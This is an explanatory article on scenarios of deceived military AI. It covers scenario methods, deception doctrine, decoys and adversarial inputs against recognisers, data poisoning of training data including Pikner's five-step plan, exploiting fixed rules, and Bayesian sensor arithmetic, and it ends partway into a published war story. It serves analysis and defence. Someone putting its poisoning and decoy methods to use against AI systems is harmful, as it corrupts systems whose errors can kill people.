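# Fictional scenarios of deceived AI systems in defence and safety analysis

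## What scenarios, forecasts and military deception are

A fictional scenario of a deceived AI system is an invented account of future events in which an opponent deliberately misleads a capable AI system and the system fails. Defence analysts write such accounts to prepare for wars that nobody has fought yet. AI safety researchers write them to think through failures before they happen. Some run to the length of a novel. Others fill a paragraph, like this one:

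> In the spring of 2031, a brigade has to cross a river. Its drones photograph the far bank every hour, and software picks out rocket launchers in the pictures. The defenders have worked out from a month of strikes what the software looks for. They set up eleven plywood launchers with small heaters inside in the woods to the north, and each night they drive one real command truck among them. The real launchers sit under barn roofs in the south. The software identifies eleven launchers in the north with high confidence. A planning program combines that result with road and weather data and recommends a crossing in the south, and the commander agrees. A swarm of armed drones, free to choose its own targets inside a marked zone, is used up attacking the plywood launchers, and the brigade crosses under fire from the real ones.

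The story gives no odds that any of this will happen. That omission makes it a scenario.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

Herman Kahn, the American strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, gave the classic definition in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), where he described scenarios as attempts to set out a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Researchers have disagreed about the word ever since. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, argued that repeated attempts to end the confusion with new definitions had not advanced the field, and built a shared definition from parts of existing ones. For stories about deceived AI, it is enough to define a scenario narrowly as an invented but reasoned account of how events could unfold, given without a claim that they will.

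A forecast, unlike a scenario, gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 15 per cent chance that decoys will cause an army to lose a river crossing before the end of 2031. After that date, anyone can check whether the event happened. Given enough forecasts from one person, a reader can also check whether the events rated at 15 per cent happened about 15 per cent of the time. The river story cannot be scored this way because it gives no probability. Whether or not an army ever loses a crossing to plywood decoys, the outcome would not prove the story wrong or show that its author was a good forecaster.

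Kahn used this difference to answer critics who complained that scenarios were so far from reality that they were misleading. He replied that analysts do not use scenarios to predict, and that they should not confine themselves to the most probable events, because events have repeatedly unfolded in ways that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. The reply is fair, but an author who disclaims prediction cannot later cite the story as evidence that the event is likely.

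In a wargame, as defined in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, players make decisions, meet friction (an active opponent, scarce resources, missing information) and then have to respond to the consequences. In the river story, the writer decides that the commander trusts the planning program, whereas a player acting as the commander in a wargame might refuse to, and the umpires would have to work out what follows. Because players' choices shape events, no two runs of a wargame are alike, and NATO's wargamers warn against using a wargame alone to predict likely outcomes. They also insist on human players, and use the term computer-assisted analysis when an automated system makes the decisions.

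One recent game only partly fits that last rule. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT that played Russia in an Arctic crisis. Humans still made the allied decisions, so the exercise arguably counts as a wargame for the allied side. Outside experts on Russia found the model's moves coherent but more measured than they would expect from the Kremlin. For instance, it never issued a nuclear threat. The model was already dated, and its instructions penalised escalation, so the result may not apply to other set-ups.

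ChatGPT served in that game as a red team, meaning people or programs assigned to act as the opponent and find weaknesses. British usage is looser. The notice for the UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook*, which the Ministry of Defence produced, extends the term to any independent and structured challenge to an organisation's plans and assumptions. In both senses, a red team tests something real. A red team that set out plywood launchers in front of the brigade's actual software would learn whether they fooled it, whereas the story only assumes that they would.

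A historical counterfactual starts from the record and changes something in it. For example, it might explore what German commanders would have done in June 1944 if they'd had software that could tell a real tank from an inflatable one. Kahn counted this kind of exercise among the uses of scenarios and named the Suez and Berlin crises as candidates, so counterfactuals and scenarios overlap. The main practical difference is that a counterfactual has to fit the known facts up to the point of change, which isn't possible for a scenario set in 2031.

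*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a method that, unlike most planning, starts from an imagined failure and works back to its causes. Before work begins, the project leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been listed, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

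In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had kept silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field, where it would take hours to run. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein also cites research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had already occurred improved people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. That figure is for the imagining itself, and Klein gives no comparable number for the meeting built around it. The method still suits this subject well, because a brigade's staff who assumed a disaster at the river and asked how the software had contributed might well have come up with the plywood story themselves.

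### From nuclear war to useful fiction

According to an EBSCO reference article, Kahn brought scenarios into planning exercises in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on military strategy, though the method's origin is debated. The best-known results appeared in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts how he worked through a series of hypothetical wars, estimating casualties and describing how survivors would live and rebuild. Nobody had data on such a war, and Kahn later wrote that scenarios could serve as artificial "case histories" where real examples were scarce. This remains one of the better arguments for writing scenarios about AI systems that armies have barely begun to use.

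Business took up the method next. According to its own *Scenario planning*, the research institute SRI was among the first to formalise it, and Royal Dutch Shell, ARCO and DuPont used its approach. Companies wanted something different from Kahn's casualty tables. The textbook *Scenario Planning in Organizations* describes a primary outcome as a shift in what decision makers see as possible, so that they adjust faster when conditions change. It also credits scenarios with "great success" in anticipating the oil shocks of the 1970s. That may overstate their predictive value, because a firm that prepares several different scenarios will often find that one of them resembles what happened.

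The version that now dominates defence writing is fictional intelligence, or FICINT. Its leading advocates are August Cole and P. W. Singer, whose novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) found readers among American admirals. Cole and Singer, in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, define FICINT as a hybrid of narrative and research analysis; "useful fiction" is their other name for it. The abbreviation copies those for established kinds of intelligence, such as HUMINT, which comes from human sources. Their rules separate it from ordinary science fiction:

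- Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development.
- The story should stay within a generation or two of the present, because beyond that the forces of change diverge too far to follow.
- Characters must behave as real people in their positions would, and plans must run into confusion and delay.
- The author does research as for a nonfiction book and shows the sources, for example in endnotes.

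Cole and Singer are less strict than Kahn about prediction. They allow that FICINT can "in some circumstances" be an act of prediction. But in the preface to a later collection, *Stories From Tomorrow*, Singer and Cole (2021) write that no story in it is a prediction or even reflects the most likely future. It is safer to attribute this later position to them.

Armed forces adopted the form quickly. The US Army Cyber Institute at West Point published Cole and Singer (2020) in *Invisible Force* as a "science fiction prototype", its term for a story based on research into future trends and threats. The research for this one was done with Arizona State University. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the British Ministry of Defence, commissioned the eight stories in *Stories From Tomorrow*. It followed them in February 2026 with a collection that reaches as far as 2122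 (Dstl, *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology*). For *NATO 2099* (2023), the NATO Defense College, which teaches senior officers and officials, invited authors to imagine the alliance on its 150th anniversary.

Two of these projects break the rule about staying within a generation or two. Florence Gaub, who edited the NATO volume, defended the long horizon in The Parliament Magazine's *Stranger than fiction* as a look at the "fringe future", which people are not watching and which need not be likely. That is a reasonable way to get planners to consider more possibilities. It helps less with deceived AI, because a reader wants to know how a particular machine fails and cannot examine a machine of 2099. The call for authors also contained a weaker argument, that a future becomes more likely when several authors "see" it. Authors who read the same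 news and novels will tend to imagine the same things, so their agreement is poor evidence of what will happen.

### Military deception and its two forms

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, defines military deception as actions that deliberately mislead an adversary's decision makers and so cause the adversary to do something, or fail to do something, that helps the deceiver's mission. The U.S. Marine Corps has a shorter definition, quoted in the news article *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024): "deliberate distortion of reality imposed on another where the deceiver gains an advantage". The Army's definition is more useful here because it requires the deception to affect what the adversary does. If a commander believes the plywood launchers are real but crosses in the north anyway, the deception hasn't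 helped the defenders.

Army planners therefore work backwards from the act they want. In the river story, the *deception objective* is for the brigade to cross in the south. The *deception target* is the commander, who has the authority to order the crossing. The *desired perception* is what the commander must believe, that the launchers are in the north. Information reaches the target through *conduits*, which here are the drones and the two programs behind them. Any point on the way that combines or slants the information is a *filter*. The defenders need to know the filters well. They added heaters because they had inferred that the software responded to warmth as well as shape.

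Deception can be worth the effort. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) cites the historian Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles between 1914 and 1969. Attackers who used neither deception nor surprise inflicted 1.1 casualties for each one they suffered. Those who used both inflicted 6.3, while those who used deception without surprise inflicted only 1.3. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of deception, since commanders with the time and intelligence to plan a ruse probably had other advantages too.

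Deception takes two forms, a distinction that Posey and Zesinger trace to the theorists Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig. One is *ambiguity-increasing* deception, in which the deceiver raises the opponent's uncertainty by making several courses of action look plausible, hoping that the opponent delays, freezes or spreads forces too thinly. Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan for Europe in the Second World War, aimed to keep Hitler guessing whether the invasion would come in France, Norway or the Balkans.

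*Ambiguity-decreasing* deception removes doubt and leaves the opponent, in the Army's phrase, "especially certain and very wrong". Operation Bolo, over North Vietnam in 1967, is a clear example. North Vietnamese pilots in new MiG-21 fighters had been intercepting American F-105s, heavily loaded bombers that flew predictable routes. Colonel Robin Olds sent F-4 fighters in their place. The F-4 crews imitated the F-105s' radio chatter and procedures and carried the same electronic jamming pods, so the defenders detected the signature they were used to. The MiGs came up expecting bombers, and the Americans shot down seven without a loss. The North Vietnamese air force then stayed on the ground for four months.

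Olds did not have to change anyone's mind. It is generally easier to reinforce an opponent's existing belief than to create a new one, a rule that planners call Magruder's principle after a Confederate general. The Army illustrates it with the Normandy landings. Hitler and his advisers already expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais, and the Allies reinforced that expectation as part of Bodyguard, so the same plan that spread doubt about the whole continent also encouraged false certainty about one coast. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, a fictitious army group under General George Patton produced radio traffic and even false wedding announcements, and the German defenders stayed in place while the real invasion happened elsewhere.

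The river story belongs in the same category as Bolo. In a version about confusion, the defenders would scatter two hundred cheap launchers along both flanks. The planning program would then change its recommendation every hour, and the commander would wait.

### The three kinds of AI system in the scenarios

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan, 2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists AI among six technologies that are changing how armies deceive. But "AI" covers very different machines, and what a deceiver has to do depends on which kind they are trying to deceive.

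A recogniser finds objects in sensor data. It takes in a photograph, heat image, radar return or sound recording and gives back a label, often with a confidence score, such as "launcher, 94 per cent". Developers usually train it on many labelled examples. Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*, recounts a US Army War College workshop scenario in which American special forces enter an East African city full of networked Chinese cameras. They wear clothing and makeup that hamper face recognition. The disguise works only on the recogniser, and a policeman might well find the makeup suspicious.

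A decision-support system combines reports and sensor data and recommends an action to a human, who makes the final decision. The planning program at the river is an example. The workshop's participants gave their imagined enemy such a system, with access to surveillance and traffic data across the city, and suggested that the American team could plant false information for it to process. A few false reports that agree with each other may be enough to deceive such a system, even if no sensor is fooled.

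Autonomous vehicles and weapons act on their own outputs, within limits people set in advance. A driverless truck steers around whatever its software labels an obstacle. An armed drone may wait for a human to approve each strike, or it may select and attack targets by itself, as the swarm does at the river.

This last kind fits awkwardly into the Army's 2019 scheme. The manual describes enemy sensors as normally a conduit to the target, who is a human decision maker. That still holds for a recogniser or a planning program, because a person at the end of the chain can object. When a drone chooses its own target, no person can intervene between the false signal and the strike, so the deception acts on the software instead of a commander. At the river, the same eleven pieces of plywood affect all three kinds of machine. The recogniser mislabels them, the planning program bases a recommendation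 on the labels, and the swarm attacks. Only the recommendation goes to a human for approval.

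## How deception makes a capable AI system fail

Images of the plywood launchers at the river reached all three machines through the drones' cameras. A deceiver can also target what a system learns, the rules and goals it follows, or the person who reads its output. All of these methods can work even when the machine processes every input as its designers intended.

Armed forces now use many AI systems that an adversary could benefit from deceiving. Bresnick and Probasco report in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems.

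### False evidence at the sensors

The deceiver works out which measurements a recogniser relies on, then builds an object or signal that produces them. The sensor records this decoy accurately. The recogniser compares the reading with patterns from its training and returns the label that fits best, which the rest of the system then treats as fact. The planning program at the river, for example, receives only the word "launcher" and a number, without the photographs.

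A crude decoy can work if it only has to fool one sensor. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden drones that Russia launches alongside armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which makes its radar echo similar enough to an armed drone's that defenders treat it as a threat. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys, argues that deceivers should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. Maurin presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

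An *adversarial input* is designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. It need not look anything like the object the model mistakes it for. A recogniser learns whatever statistical regularities separate its training examples, including some that mean nothing to a person. A painted pattern that a soldier would take for bad camouflage could contain enough of these regularities for the recogniser to label it "launcher".

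Deceivers can rarely falsify everything, so they have to choose what to falsify. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) treats that choice as an optimisation problem. A robot moves between cells towards a goal, and range sensors show it only part of its surroundings. The researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step on incomplete information. Each alteration to a sensor counts towards a fixed limit, and their program searches for the alterations within that limit that are most likely to send the robot to a decoy goal. Defenders can run the same calculation on their own network to find out which sensors an attacker would target first.

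### Corrupted learning

Data poisoning means planting false or altered examples in the data a model learns from. The deceiver acts months or years before the battle. The developers train the model on the tainted examples and then test it on more data from the same source, so the test may well miss the flaw, and the error shows up when the model is used in battle.

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. One way to poison data is to break into the opponent's computers. Jacob Simpson, in a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian defence publication, suggests another way that needs no break-in. Nobody has data from a war that hasn't happened, so developers will train partly on simulations based on intelligence assessments. An opponent who misleads the intelligence analysts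 therefore causes the developers to poison their own data.

A US Army officer worked this idea into a full concept. Pikner (2021), in *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035*, supposes that an opponent has a hidden network of sensors and long-range weapons that can keep American forces out of a region, and that by 2035 it will use machine learning to merge sensor data into proposed targets. The plan, which appeared in Military Review (2021), runs roughly as follows:

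1. In peacetime, special teams record everything that American units give off, including heat, radio signals, social media posts and contracts with local firms.
2. The units save many of their concealment measures for a real crisis. If they practised radio silence on every exercise, the opponent would learn to look for other signs that are harder to hide.
3. The units also simulate and mask signatures while the opponent is watching, in order to influence the data on which it trains its software.
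4. In a crisis, the real units hide the signs that the opponent has learned to look for, and deception units reproduce them somewhere else.
5. The opponent's software proposes phantom targets. To confirm or strike them, the opponent switches on radars and moves missiles out of hiding, and American forces attack what has come into view.

The last step is the purpose of the plan. Pikner thinks it will be almost impossible to hide completely from so many kinds of sensor, and that it's more practical to offer false targets and use the opponent's reaction to find its weapons.

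The plan depends on the opponent continuing to trust the data it collected in peacetime. Simpson expects poisoning to give only an initial advantage, because a system that keeps learning will correct itself once the fighting starts. Maurin makes a similar point about decoys, which may work at first but will fail against a system that has since trained on confirmed examples of them. A model that never updates can keep making the same mistake for years, but continuous learning creates a different weakness. Simpson describes "slow attacks" on computer networks, in which an intruder increases its activity so gradually that the security software learns to classify it as normal.

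### Known triggers and fixed objectives

Some systems fail even though every label is correct. In another of Simpson's examples, an opponent's warning software counts Australian military transport flights and treats a sudden rise as a sign of attack. Suppose the Australians learn that the alarm goes off at forty flights a day, so they fly only thirty-eight. The sensors count the flights correctly, but the software reports nothing unusual while the force builds up.

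A deceiver can also deliberately trigger a system's rule. The river swarm attacks whatever fits its description of a launcher, so the defenders keep giving it things that fit until it has nothing left to attack with. Even a sensible rule can be exploited this way. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei discuss software that correctly withholds fire from medical convoys, which lets an attacker protect itself by transmitting a medical convoy's signals. They argue that consistency creates the vulnerability, because when a system always applies the same rule, an opponent can probe it until its behaviour is predictable.

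This kind of deception is much older than software. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, writing for the Modern War Institute, give the example of the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE. Hannibal put his weaker troops in the centre, and the Romans, who could see almost all of his army, attacked there as he expected. His stronger troops then closed in from both sides. Askew and Salinas similarly recommend feeding an enemy's AI accurate but misleading data. Better sensors would not have helped the Romans, because what they saw was accurate, and would not help the software that counts flights for the same reason.

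### Confident outputs and human trust

When a human makes the final decision, the deceiver has to get that person to accept a false conclusion, and the machine may make this easier. At the river, the planning program combines eleven photograph labels, each with its own confidence score, into one recommended crossing point. The recommendation does not show the commander how uncertain the individual labels were. A tired commander with an hour to decide may well accept it even if a scout has reported something odd in the south. This tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it is called *automation bias*.

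The confidence score makes matters worse because it usually reflects how well an input fits the patterns from training, and a good decoy fits them very well. Unless the developers trained the recogniser on decoys, the score does not show whether someone has faked the input.

The IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems can contribute to mistaken targets and unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. The human's ability to catch mistakes depends on the kind of output. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that an operator can, at least in principle, verify that a classifier has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, and developers can retrain it if it was wrong. A plan written by a language model is harder to check because it involves many judgements, and no single fact settles whether it is right.

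Pikner expects the problem to build up over time. As long as the software seems able to answer everything, staff officers who can do the same work by hand lose status and practice. When it then fails and nobody trusts it, the officers who could have replaced it are out of practice.

A deceiver can also benefit from distrust. Simpson makes the enemy's loss of trust the central goal, and suggests that one successful deception might permanently damage confidence in a system's predictions. Officers would then second-guess correct outputs and decide more slowly. The claim that the damage would be permanent is speculative, since armies often go back to equipment that has failed them once, but a deceiver could still benefit if officers trusted the system too much at first and too little afterwards.

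### How three sensors can add nothing

Commanders often have several sensors on the same target, and agreement between them feels like strong evidence. They can work out when it is by using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the target is real before looking by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the target is real divided by its probability if the target is fake.

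Suppose a ship-sized contact appears at sea. From past experience, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is a real ship and not a decoy, a probability of 80 per cent. Three sensors examine it: a radar, a heat camera and a radio receiver. Each shows the expected signature with probability 0.9 if the ship is real and 0.1 if the contact is a crude decoy. One hit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If the sensors are independent, three hits multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, so the new odds are

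4 × 729 = 2,916 to 1.

That is a probability of 99.97 per cent, and few commanders would ask for more.

Now suppose that the opponent has built a better decoy, which reproduces all three signatures together with probability 0.8. A real ship still produces three hits with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The likelihood ratio is 0.729 divided by 0.8, or about 0.91, and the odds become

4 × 0.91 ≈ 3.6 to 1.

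The probability of a real ship is now about 78 per cent, slightly lower than before anyone looked, because the decoy is a little more likely than a real ship to produce three hits.

The arithmetic in the first calculation is correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the decoy is crude and that the sensors' errors are independent. The effect of each assumption can be measured separately. A decoy might still fool any one sensor only one time in ten, but always fool all three or none, perhaps because a single generator powers all its equipment. Three hits from this decoy would have a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which alone divides the odds by 100. Raising the decoy's success rate from 0.1 to 0.8 divides them by another 8.

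| What the decoy does | Probability of three hits from a decoy | Odds of a real ship after three hits | Probability of a real ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools each sensor independently, one time in ten | 0.001 | 2,916 to 1 | 99.97% |
| Fools all three together one time in ten, otherwise none | 0.1 | 29 to 1 | 96.7% |
| Fools all three together eight times in ten | 0.8 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |

In this example, assuming independence does far more damage than assuming a crude decoy. Engineers have good reason to assume independence, since it keeps the mathematics manageable. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method for working out which of a machine's sensors an attacker has corrupted. It assumes "for tractability" that attacks on different sensors are independent, and calls this reasonable because a powerful attacker could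 target any sensor. But a powerful attacker is also the one most likely to target several at once. If each of three sensors has a 5 per cent chance of being under attack, independence puts the chance of a simultaneous attack on all three at one in 8,000 before any alerts arrive. That figure could be far too low against an opponent who plans such attacks.

### Tangredi's argument for more sensors

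Retired US Navy captain Sam Tangredi thinks that the whole approach to military AI rests on a bad assumption about data. The argument of Tangredi (2021), in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, has four premises:

1. AI systems compare new data statistically with past data, so their conclusions are no better than the data they receive.
2. Developers of commercial AI assume that the data are honest. A retailer's predictions would be useless if customers routinely lied about what they wanted.
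3. War does not supply honest data. Opponents deceive deliberately, and China and Russia can do so on a scale that the United States has not faced since the Cold War.
4. The Pentagon is relying on commercial AI as the basis for its military decision aids.

It follows that these aids are likely to fail in a war between great powers unless their designers plan for deception from the start.

Tangredi suggests that readers who have never played tennis try deceiving an AI system at home by clicking on racquets and tennis shoes at an online shop. The advertising software will soon classify them as tennis players. A sensor that could detect whether they had ever been on a court would expose the error. Tangredi therefore wants investment in sensors to match or exceed investment in AI. Buyers should also ask whether a system's data will be available when an enemy is interfering, whether the system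 still helps when some of the data are missing or wrong, and whether its designers can make it anticipate and identify deception.

The second premise is too strong, because commercial developers do plan for deception. Banks have always dealt with fraud, and email providers with spam. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) cites research on fake reviews in online marketplaces. These reviews tend to lack concrete details, such as where things were, and a detector can look for that lack. But the deceivers that commercial developers plan for are far weaker than a hostile state, and this milder premise is enough to support Tangredi's conclusion.

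The remedy is less convincing, because an extra sensor helps only if the decoy's builders did not plan for it. Suppose the navy adds a fourth sensor to the ship example, with the same error rates as the others, to measure something the builders did not think of. If it finds nothing, the odds of a real ship fall from 3.6 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29 per cent. If it gets a hit, the odds rise to about 33 to 1. But if the builders knew about the fourth sensor and the decoy reproduces all four signatures with probability 0.8, four hits leave the odds at 3.3 to 1, so the navy learns nothing useful from the extra sensor.

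Tangredi's own history of the period after the Cold War supports the same conclusion. American forces came to see more sensors as the likely solution to deception because they had been fighting opponents, such as Iraq and the Taliban, who could not deceive the sensors American forces already had.

### Geist's argument that more data is no cure

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, takes almost the opposite view. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that more sensor data will not enable AI to track an opponent's mobile missile launchers and submarines well enough for a surprise attack to destroy them all. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) distinguishes two reasons for this.

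One difficulty is that any of the data may be false. To make sense of doubtful reports, an analyst or a program needs a theory of which ones to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the reports. Collecting more reports to support the theory doesn't help, because they may be false too. In the ship example, the answer depended on whether the decoy's success rate was 0.001 or 0.8, which could not be determined from the three sensors' readings.

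The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Many arrangements of enemy forces could have produced the same sensor readings. More data rule out some of them, but every new reading also has to fit with all the earlier ones. Geist argues that the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power, so the answer could come far too late for a commander to use.

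Lin qualifies this second reason. The result applies to the worst case, and a typical battlefield may be much easier. Programs can also look for approximate answers, which often take far less work. Both points are less reassuring against an opponent who knows how the software works and can look for arrangements that it handles badly, although building these out of real trucks and radios may be expensive. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest that deceivers could also exploit the shortcuts in approximate methods.

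The first reason is stronger because it would hold even for a computer of unlimited speed. Sensors can still help, as the fourth sensor in the ship example shows. Tangredi is right about sensors that measure something the deceiver has not covered, and Geist is right about the rest. The advantage of each new sensor probably shrinks with time, since the deceiver will try to learn about it.

Geist and Blumenthal also expect AI to help the deceiver directly, through automated planners they call "fog of war machines" that make an opponent's information worse. They point to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. An army could train such a pair on perfect records of its own launchers' signatures, while its opponent would have only a few noisy glimpses to learn from. The army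 could then add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that a program built to detect fakes would reject it. It could also produce scenes that make no sense to humans or machines, which would deceive by increasing ambiguity, as Operation Bodyguard did with Hitler.

According to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review, Geist's later book adds both physical objects designed to trick classifiers and false information fed to the opponent in real time. Parts of this are under development. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* that the US Department of Defense is seeking decoy phones that would imitate real people well enough to fool an enemy's AI. Such phones are still a long way from an automatic planner that coordinates thousands of decoys.

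### Systems that model the deceiver

Both arguments seem to assume a rather naive machine. A more capable system could reason about who might be trying to deceive it, what they know about its sensors and what they would build. It could treat agreement between three sensors as slightly suspicious. Tangredi himself wants systems that anticipate deception, and AI has improved greatly since he and Geist first wrote.

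Modelling the deceiver helps with overconfidence. Suppose the ship-recognition system assumes that one decoy in ten is good and the rest are crude. Three hits then give odds of 36 to 1 instead of 2,916 to 1. Assuming even one good decoy in a hundred lowers the odds to about 324 to 1. Even a system of modest ability can do this if its designers have included the possibility of good decoys.

But a system that corrects its confidence may still not know what it is looking at. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates this with fireflies. A predator imitates the mating flash of its prey, and at first the prey mistakes the flash for good evidence of a mate. Eventually the prey population adapts, so that a flash means "mate or predator". The prey is no longer misled, but because mates and predators send the same signal, the likelihood ratio between them is one and the flash cannot help the prey tell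 them apart. Likewise, a system that knows all about the good decoy correctly answers 78 per cent, which is roughly where it started. The deceiver can no longer make the system falsely certain, but the system still can't identify the ship.

To do better, the system has to find something that the deceiver failed to copy. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* notes that a receiver can detect some false GPS signals because they lack the natural variation in carrier phase. In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) analyse a predator that hides the sound of its approach in the noises of a forest. In a safe forest, each noise is independent of the last. An approaching predator adds noise of its own, and in the model's equilibrium this produces streaks that become more likely to continue the longer they last. Prey that understood the predator's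 problem could listen for these streaks. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018), the target can also investigate and obtain evidence that is probably, though not certainly, correct, while the deceiver has to weigh the drawbacks and risks of the attempt.

However, both sides can become more capable. Lin notes that the hiding side knows its own forces best and can test countermeasures in simulation, while the searching side has to guess them. Geist and Blumenthal go further and write that wrong assumptions will produce wrong conclusions even in "superintelligent AI". That is hard to dispute as a point of logic, but it leaves open how often such a system would hold wrong assumptions. A system that considered many more possibilities than its designers had would presumably hold fewer. The objection therefore succeeds against stories in which a very capable AI is completely certain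 and completely wrong for no stated reason. It is much weaker against stories in which the AI can't tell, or in which it recognises the danger and the commander overrules it.

### Whether a machine without beliefs can be deceived

In ordinary usage, deceiving someone means making them believe something false. If software has no beliefs, perhaps nobody can deceive it, and "deceived AI" is just a figure of speech for a malfunction.

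Several definitions avoid the problem. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception between organisms as a kind of mimicry. *Formalizing Deception* defines deception by its effect on a decision. In its example, an interrogator must decide whether a suspect is guilty, and an all-knowing observer wants the interrogator to get it right. Observations are deceptive if the observer would rather the interrogator decided without them. The three hits from the good decoy are deceptive by this definition, because they raised a naive system's confidence in a ship that wasn't there from 80 per cent to 99.97 per cent, and an informed observer would have wanted the system to ignore them.

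This definition is slightly too wide, because random noise that happened to look like a ship would also qualify. The Army's definition of military deception adds the condition that someone misled the opponent on purpose. Together, the two definitions suggest that a person deceives a machine by deliberately arranging its inputs so that its output serves the deceiver and defeats the purpose its operators use it for. An engineer can test for this failure knowing only the machine's purpose, inputs and output, because the combined definition does not require the machine to believe anything.

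The type of deception matters to lawyers because some deceptions are crimes. Decoys and false radio traffic are generally lawful ruses, but Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*, which means leading them to trust that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is a standard example. The article refers to leading the adversary "to believe", but White, Kwik and Velenczei write, "A fooled AI system does not believe."

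On a strict reading, an attacker who sends false medical signals to an automated defence has not invited any person's confidence, and so has not committed perfidy. White, Kwik and Velenczei reject this reading. They propose a functional test, under which a system has relied on a signal of protection if the signal causes it to hold back an otherwise lawful attack. Their main argument is that allowing this deception would give armies a reason to make their systems ignore ambulances, because the more faithfully a system is programmed to spare them, the easier it is to exploit.

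That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, and it fits the rule's stated purpose, but it is still an interpretation of a text written for human adversaries. It also gets harder to apply as the signals get stranger. For example, an attacker might broadcast what sounds like random noise but causes the opposing software to output "medical convoy", without using any emblem a person would recognise. White, Kwik and Velenczei would look to the attacker's intent there too. They attribute that intent to the people who design, deploy or direct the attacking system, so the rule can apply even if neither machine has a mind.

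Deception also raises the question of who is responsible for the harm when a deceived system attacks the wrong place. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, considers an army that uses false signals to make its forces appear to be in a place where there happen to be civilians. Under the Oslo Manual, a set of rules compiled by legal experts, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use. Corn doubts that corrupting an opponent's decisions amounts to seizing control, partly because that view could excuse the deceived side from its own duty to take precautions. If a planted signal led an army's software to direct missiles at a village, the army would still have to explain why it had trusted the software.

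## Five published scenarios and where the failure lies in each

Published scenarios rarely use a definition of deception as strict as the one in the last section, and a story that seems to be about a deceived machine may really be about a hurried commander. One way to check is to remove the deception from the story, change nothing else, and ask whether the disaster still happens. The answers differ considerably across the five scenarios below, which appeared between 2024 and 2026.

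### The towed hulk

*Deceive or Die* (Phelps, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, opens with a short war story. The forward headquarters of the US Army's 25th Infantry Division is under jungle cover on a Pacific island and has kept radio silence for 72 hours. A surveillance feed, connected to the division's "AI-enabled mission command suite", shows an enemy destroyer drifting alone. Its engines seem to have failed after an apparent engine-room fire, its radar and sonar are on, and its crew is sending unencrypted distress calls. The operations officer sees a chance to break the enemy's blockade. The commander hesitates, then agrees and tells the staff to be quick.

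To arrange the strike, the headquarters sends a five-second microwave burst to a relay satellite. At a distant airstrip, two F-35 pilots briefly switch on their radars. The crew of the submarine USS Charlotte sends a short signal to verify the target's acoustic signature before firing. Chinese satellites have been listening for such transmissions, and an AI network locates and cross-references the three and passes the coordinates to missile units on the mainland. Missiles destroy the headquarters and the airstrip, and torpedoes close in on the submarine.

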